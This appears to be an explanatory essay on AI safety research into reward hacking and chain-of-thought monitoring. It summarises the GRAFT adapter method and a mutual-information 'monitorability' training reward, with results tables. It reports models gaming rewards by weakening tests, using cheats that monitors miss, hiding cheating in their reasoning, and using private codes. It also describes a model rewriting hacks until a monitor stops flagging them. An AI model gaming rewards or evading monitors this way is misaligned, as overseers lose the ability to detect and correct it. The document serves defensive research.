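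Redwood also suggested an automated test of whether the reasoning affects the reward. The developer changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt, has the grader score it again and looks for a difference. If the reasoning matters in only 0.1% of cases, the developer would need about 3,000 altered records for a 95% chance of including one such case. A developer could avoid needing so many records by inserting the statement it is worried about, such as a plan to gain power, into every record. This would also directly test the reviewer's example, as long as the graders still exist.

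OpenAI's system shows that a company can run checks automatically, even on training that finished earlier. But OpenAI made its announcement after releasing the affected models. A company enforcing a ban needs to run the same check before each training run begins and block the run if a grader can see the reasoning. One commenter on the criticism of Anthropic pointed out that software companies routinely run tests like this before deploying new code.

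Anthropic's safety argument depends on such checks. Anthropic uses monitors to watch for reward hacking during training but says it does not train against them. To test one monitor, it asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacks that the monitor reliably caught. After a single rewrite, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough for it to count as a severe issue. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because the monitor plays no part in the reward, but that holds only if no error in the reward code makes the reward depend on the monitor.

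## Two training methods that do not reward a model for evading the monitor

Penalizing a model for cheating that a monitor flags means it earns more reward when its cheating goes unflagged. In October 2026, two groups of researchers each published a method that avoids this problem. One method uses a monitor during training but leaves its verdicts out of the reward. The other uses no monitor and rewards a model for writing reasoning that makes its answer easier to predict.

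### How GRAFT confines cheating to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues designed Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning, or GRAFT, for monitors with blind spots. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, called adapters, to each of its layers. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the two adapters together amount to about 0.7% of the model's size. The developer will keep one adapter and discard the other. Training then works as follows:

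1. The model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on and earns the ordinary reward, whether or not the monitor flags the attempt.
2. An unflagged attempt updates both adapters.
3. A flagged attempt updates only the adapter that the developer will discard, at double strength.
4. The model also practises with only the other adapter switched on, normally on separate tasks that offer no way to cheat, so that this adapter learns to work alone.
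5. After training, the developer deletes the discard adapter.

The doubling in step 3 prevents an implicit penalty for being flagged. Without it, a flagged cheat would update one adapter at normal strength while an unflagged cheat would update two, so training would reinforce the flagged cheat only about half as much.

In the earlier example of four attempts at a programming problem, both cheats earn 1 point under GRAFT and score equally far above the average of the unflagged attempts. For the adapter that the developer keeps, this training step has nearly the same effect as dropping the flagged attempt, but the two methods diverge over many steps. Dropping flagged attempts reinforces only the unflagged cheat, while GRAFT reinforces both, so under GRAFT the model has no incentive to switch from one cheat to the other.

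### The banana example

Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with SmolLM2-135M, a very small model that answers questions about household objects. A correct answer earns 1 point. On questions about colour, a flaw in the reward adds 0.1 points for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags the last three words but never "indeed". The table uses the researchers' penalty for this task, 10 points per flag.

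| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Ordinary reward | Flagged | Reward with penalty | Adapters updated by GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 | Both |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 | Discard adapter only |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 | Both |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 | Discard adapter only |

Without a penalty, the model often used both "indeed" and "actually", but with the penalty it consistently used "indeed", which had become part of the highest-scoring answer.

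The researchers built six small environments of this sort. Models trained with a penalty, or with flagged attempts dropped, still cheated, almost always in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT reduced cheating more than any other method tested, but it did use some penalties in these tests. About a fifth of the attempts trained only the kept adapter, on the same tasks, with a 2-point penalty for each flagged attempt.

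### A number puzzle with three ways to cheat

In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to combine numbers such as 44, 19 and 35 into an expression that equals a target, and return both its solution and the program that checks it. It earned full reward if the solution passed the returned check, so it could cheat by weakening the check or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every attempt that replaced the check with one that always passes, but no other kind of cheat. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model to cheat occasionally, and it then did so in 4.7% of attempts.

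With a penalty, the model stopped using the detectable cheat but used an undetectable one in about 26% of attempts, and the size of the penalty made little difference. Ward and colleagues ranked the models trained by methods other than GRAFT, using only the figures available to a developer who knew only about the detectable cheat. The top-ranked model had been trained with a penalty and actually cheated in 28% of attempts.

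The GRAFT model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers removed the discard adapter, cheating of all kinds fell to 1.6%, averaged over eight runs. On a version of the puzzle that offered no way to cheat, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the base model's and roughly equal to that of the best alternatives. (An appendix table lists the two models' rates as 79.2% and 60.2%, a gap of 19 points, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.) When the researchers updated both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts. The drop in cheating therefore came from the monitor's flags rather than from deleting parameters.

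Undetectable cheats never became common during training, likely because the model already earned full reward with the detectable cheat and had little to gain from finding another. This explanation depends on every problem in the puzzle allowing every kind of cheat. If some problems allowed only the undetectable kind, the model would have a reason to learn it, and those attempts would update the adapter that the developer keeps.

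That explanation is incomplete, because GRAFT also worked in some small environments where the model kept producing undetectable cheats. The discard adapter may already make such cheats likely, so they cause smaller updates elsewhere, or it may absorb most of each update. Ward and colleagues say their evidence for both ideas is limited.

They also tried a version without reinforcement learning, in which Qwen3-32B learned from records of coding agents. Half of the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while a model trained only on honest records cheated on about 30% of them. Refusing such an instruction is not always desirable, though. Without the instruction, most methods produced little cheating. The researchers did only one training run for each method.

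### What GRAFT costs and where it fails

GRAFT often left models worse at the intended task than a penalty did. Unflagged honest attempts update both adapters, so some useful skill may be lost with the adapter that the developer deletes. The practice in step 4 limits this loss. Without this practice, performance in the small environments fell to near zero in two cases and below the untrained model in a third, though skipping it made no significant difference in the number puzzle. A developer may struggle to find practice tasks known to have no loopholes.

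A model that cheats in every attempt has no honest successes to learn from. This happened in one version of a sorting task, where a penalty worked slightly better because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more problems.

The kind of cheat that the monitor misses also matters more than how many it misses. When the researchers made the monitor overlook 90% of detectable cheats at random, GRAFT often still reduced cheating considerably. In an arithmetic task, they swapped the detectable and undetectable cheats, which lowered the share of the untrained model's cheats that the monitor could detect from about four fifths to about one fifth. After the swap, the GRAFT model cheated at a rate of about 60%. When misses are random, the discard adapter still has some examples of every kind of cheat to learn from, but it gets no examples of a common kind of cheat if the monitor always misses it.

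Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail, and they did not measure how common such failures are. Their monitors in reinforcement learning were simple rules, so language-model monitors may behave differently. A simpler method, inoculation prompting, matched GRAFT when only half of the number puzzles allowed cheating. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable or wanted, and removes this instruction afterwards.

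GRAFT is also a poor choice for misbehaviour that does harm during training, because it keeps reinforcing flagged cheats until the developer deletes the adapter. For example, it would not have discouraged OpenAI's agent from contacting a public chatbot in September 2026.

### A reward for informative reasoning

The other method changes the reasoning that a monitor reads. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues add a separate stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning makes its own answer easier to predict. For one attempt, the reward is

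r = [ln P(o | x, z) − ln P̄(o | x)] ÷ length of o

where x is the prompt, z is the reasoning and o is the answer. P(o | x, z) is the probability that the model gives this answer after this reasoning. P̄(o | x) is the average probability of the same answer after each chain of thought in the group of attempts at that prompt.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question with a one-word answer. One attempt's answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning of each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. If all four chains of thought are bland and the answer has a probability of 0.3 after each, the reward is zero. The average reward over many attempts estimates mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. Anwar and colleagues cap the reward for the most informative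 quarter of attempts in each group so training concentrates on improving the rest.

The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities. Nobody has to define misbehaviour, label examples of it or run a monitor, so the reward gives the model no information about how to get past any particular monitor.

The reward also takes no account of what the words mean to a human reader. A model could begin its reasoning with one stock phrase before every honest program and another before every cheat. Its reasoning would then predict its answers well, but only for a reader who knew the code. To discourage such private codes, the researchers limit how far the answers that follow a given chain of thought may change:

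average of [P_new(o | x, z) ÷ P_start(o | x, z) − 1]² ≤ ε

Here P_start is the model before this stage of training, P_new is the model being trained, and the average is over the answers that the starting model would give. The quantity on the left is the chi-squared divergence, and ε is its upper limit. If a chain of thought used to lead to honest programs 90% of the time and cheats 10% of the time, reversing those shares would give a divergence of at least 7.1. In the main experiment, ε was 0.4.

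The model can still change how often it writes each kind of reasoning, so it can become more predictable either by admitting when it cheats or by switching to honest reasoning followed by honest work. Anwar and colleagues call the first route revelation and the second replacement, and their reward does not favour either.

### Partly undoing learned obfuscation

To test the method, the researchers first produced a model that cheated and hid it. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simple Python problems, with one reward for passing two visible tests and another for reasoning that a monitor classified as honest. They did three runs and picked the model that cheated most. A program counted as a cheat if it passed the visible tests but failed the full set, which included a hidden test. They then trained this model for 3,000 steps on the new reward, with no reward for passing tests or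 avoiding flags.

| Model | Cheating | Correct programs | Recall on cheats | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, with the constraint (five runs) | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After, without the constraint (three runs) | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the constraint, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

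The version without the constraint had the better result on cheating, but about 69% of its programs were neither cheats nor correct, compared with about 25% with the constraint. It had largely stopped writing programs that passed even the visible tests. The monitor also wrongly flagged a fifth of its non-cheating attempts, and results varied widely between runs.

The model mostly stopped cheating instead of admitting it. Anwar and colleagues showed this by giving the original, obfuscating model the reasoning that the retrained models had written. It then wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own reasoning. The retrained models did so 48.2% of the time with the same reasoning. The original model could already solve the problems honestly, and the new training made it write the reasoning that led to honest solutions.

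The method also partly repaired the model that had learned concealment from documents. Denials of product defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and recall on the remaining denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Without the constraint, denials disappeared, so the constraint can preserve some bad behaviour as well as useful skills.

The method also helped with models that had not learned to obfuscate. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, one monitor's average accuracy on safe and unsafe responses rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The main drawback was longer reasoning. In one test on a model trained to reason briefly, the method restored 56% of the model's lost monitorability but reversed about a fifth of the reduction in length.

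### Using the same reward while training against a monitor

The researchers had first used this reward as a regulariser, a term that counteracts an unwanted effect of the main reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, added it to a reward that already depended on a monitor. They tried three tasks with known loopholes:

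- In the Python task, a program had to pass two visible tests.
- In the mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In the translation task, the model turned mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and the grader checked only whether the result compiled.

Each cell gives the cheating rate first and the monitor's accuracy second.

| Task | No monitor in the reward | Monitor in the reward | Monitor and regulariser |
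|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 95.7%, 92.5% | 72.0%, 28.5% | 11.9%, 88.9% |
| Mathematics | 99.1%, 31.9% | 96.9%, 6.4% | 1.3%, 94.3% |
| Translation into Lean | 85.1%, 16.0% | 98.4%, 0.8% | 25.8%, 51.2% |

In the translation task, the model cheated more often with the monitor in the reward (98.4% of attempts) than without it (85.1%). A repeat with a different model, Gemma-4-12B, gave 97.6% and 83.2%. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, the model cheated less under a penalty, so the direction of the effect depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues do not isolate the cause. The monitor may have often flagged honest attempts, which would make submitting an empty statement that compiles relatively more rewarding.

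The regulariser greatly reduced cheating in all three tasks, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence that a monitor can catch the remaining cheats. In the Python task, 11.9% of attempts were cheats, so a monitor that never flagged anything would be 88.1% accurate, almost the same as the real monitor's 88.9%. In the other two tasks, such a monitor would be more accurate than the real one. The recall figures from the later experiment are better evidence of a monitor's ability to catch these cheats.

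A model might also raise the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. In the translation task, 53% of the chains of thought contained the complete final answer, but deleting the copies barely changed the monitor's accuracy. After the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B how the reward worked and how to exploit it, a judge found deliberate attempts in only about 1% of cases. A more capable model might try more often or with more success.

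A more serious weakness of the regulariser is that a model can predict its answer from a code that only it can decode. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a small model for solving equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. In one of five runs with the regulariser, the model stopped trying to mislead the monitor and reasoned clearly. In three, it left out steps or wrote errors that it ignored in its final answer. In the remaining run, its reasoning became an unreadable code and it failed to solve most of the equations. The constraint in the later method is meant to address this problem.

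### What would still escape

GRAFT needs the monitor to catch cheats that have enough in common with the ones it misses. Monitorability training doesn't need examples of cheating, but its reward depends on differences between attempts at the same prompt, so a model has little reason to mention a habit that all the attempts share. The models that Yan and Hewitt trained to exceed a word limit did so in every answer, so their reasoning could predict what an answer would say without mentioning that it would be too long.

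The constraint keeps the new model close to the starting one, so if the starting model already used a private code, the constraint would help to preserve it.

Developers sometimes want to know about the model itself rather than its answers, such as whether it suspects a test. In an earlier version of the regulariser paper, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on prompts that asked for harmful or deceptive acts, some with obvious signs of being tests. The share of chains of thought that mentioned being evaluated rose from 11.8% to 28.1% under the strictest limit on changes to the model's answers, and fell to 7.2% under the loosest. In both cases the model also complied with far fewer requests, so the researchers could not tell whether training had revealed existing suspicions or changed the model's behaviour more broadly.

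### Reversible obfuscation and entrenched bureaucracies

Crozier's maintenance men opposed any reform that threatened their privileges. Change in the French agencies came through crises and usually left the organisation more centralised. By contrast, a few thousand training steps removed most of the obfuscating model's hidden cheating, even though the training used no information about what the cheating was. Anwar and colleagues' method also adds no new penalty that a model could learn to evade. In these respects, obfuscation looks much less entrenched than the privileges Crozier described.

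However, the experiment made reversal easier by removing the rewards that had produced the obfuscation. A reform of the Industrial Monopoly did not have that advantage, because the machines still broke down and only the maintenance men could repair them. A developer who wants a model to keep learning will normally bring back the reward for passing tests, including its loopholes. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the improvement would survive further training or renewed pressure from a monitor. One could test this by repeating the original training on a repaired model and a fresh copy, then comparing how soon each starts to conceal its cheating. If the repaired model relapsed much faster, the obfuscation would be more entrenched than these results suggest.

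Crozier also traced part of the problem to the people in charge, who heard about errors late or not at all. A developer whose monitor flags almost nothing is in a similar position, because a model that hides its cheating does not appear to need repair. Since the method requires no labelled cheats, the developer could apply it to every model as a routine precaution. The drawback would be longer reasoning, even in models that appear to have nothing wrong with them.
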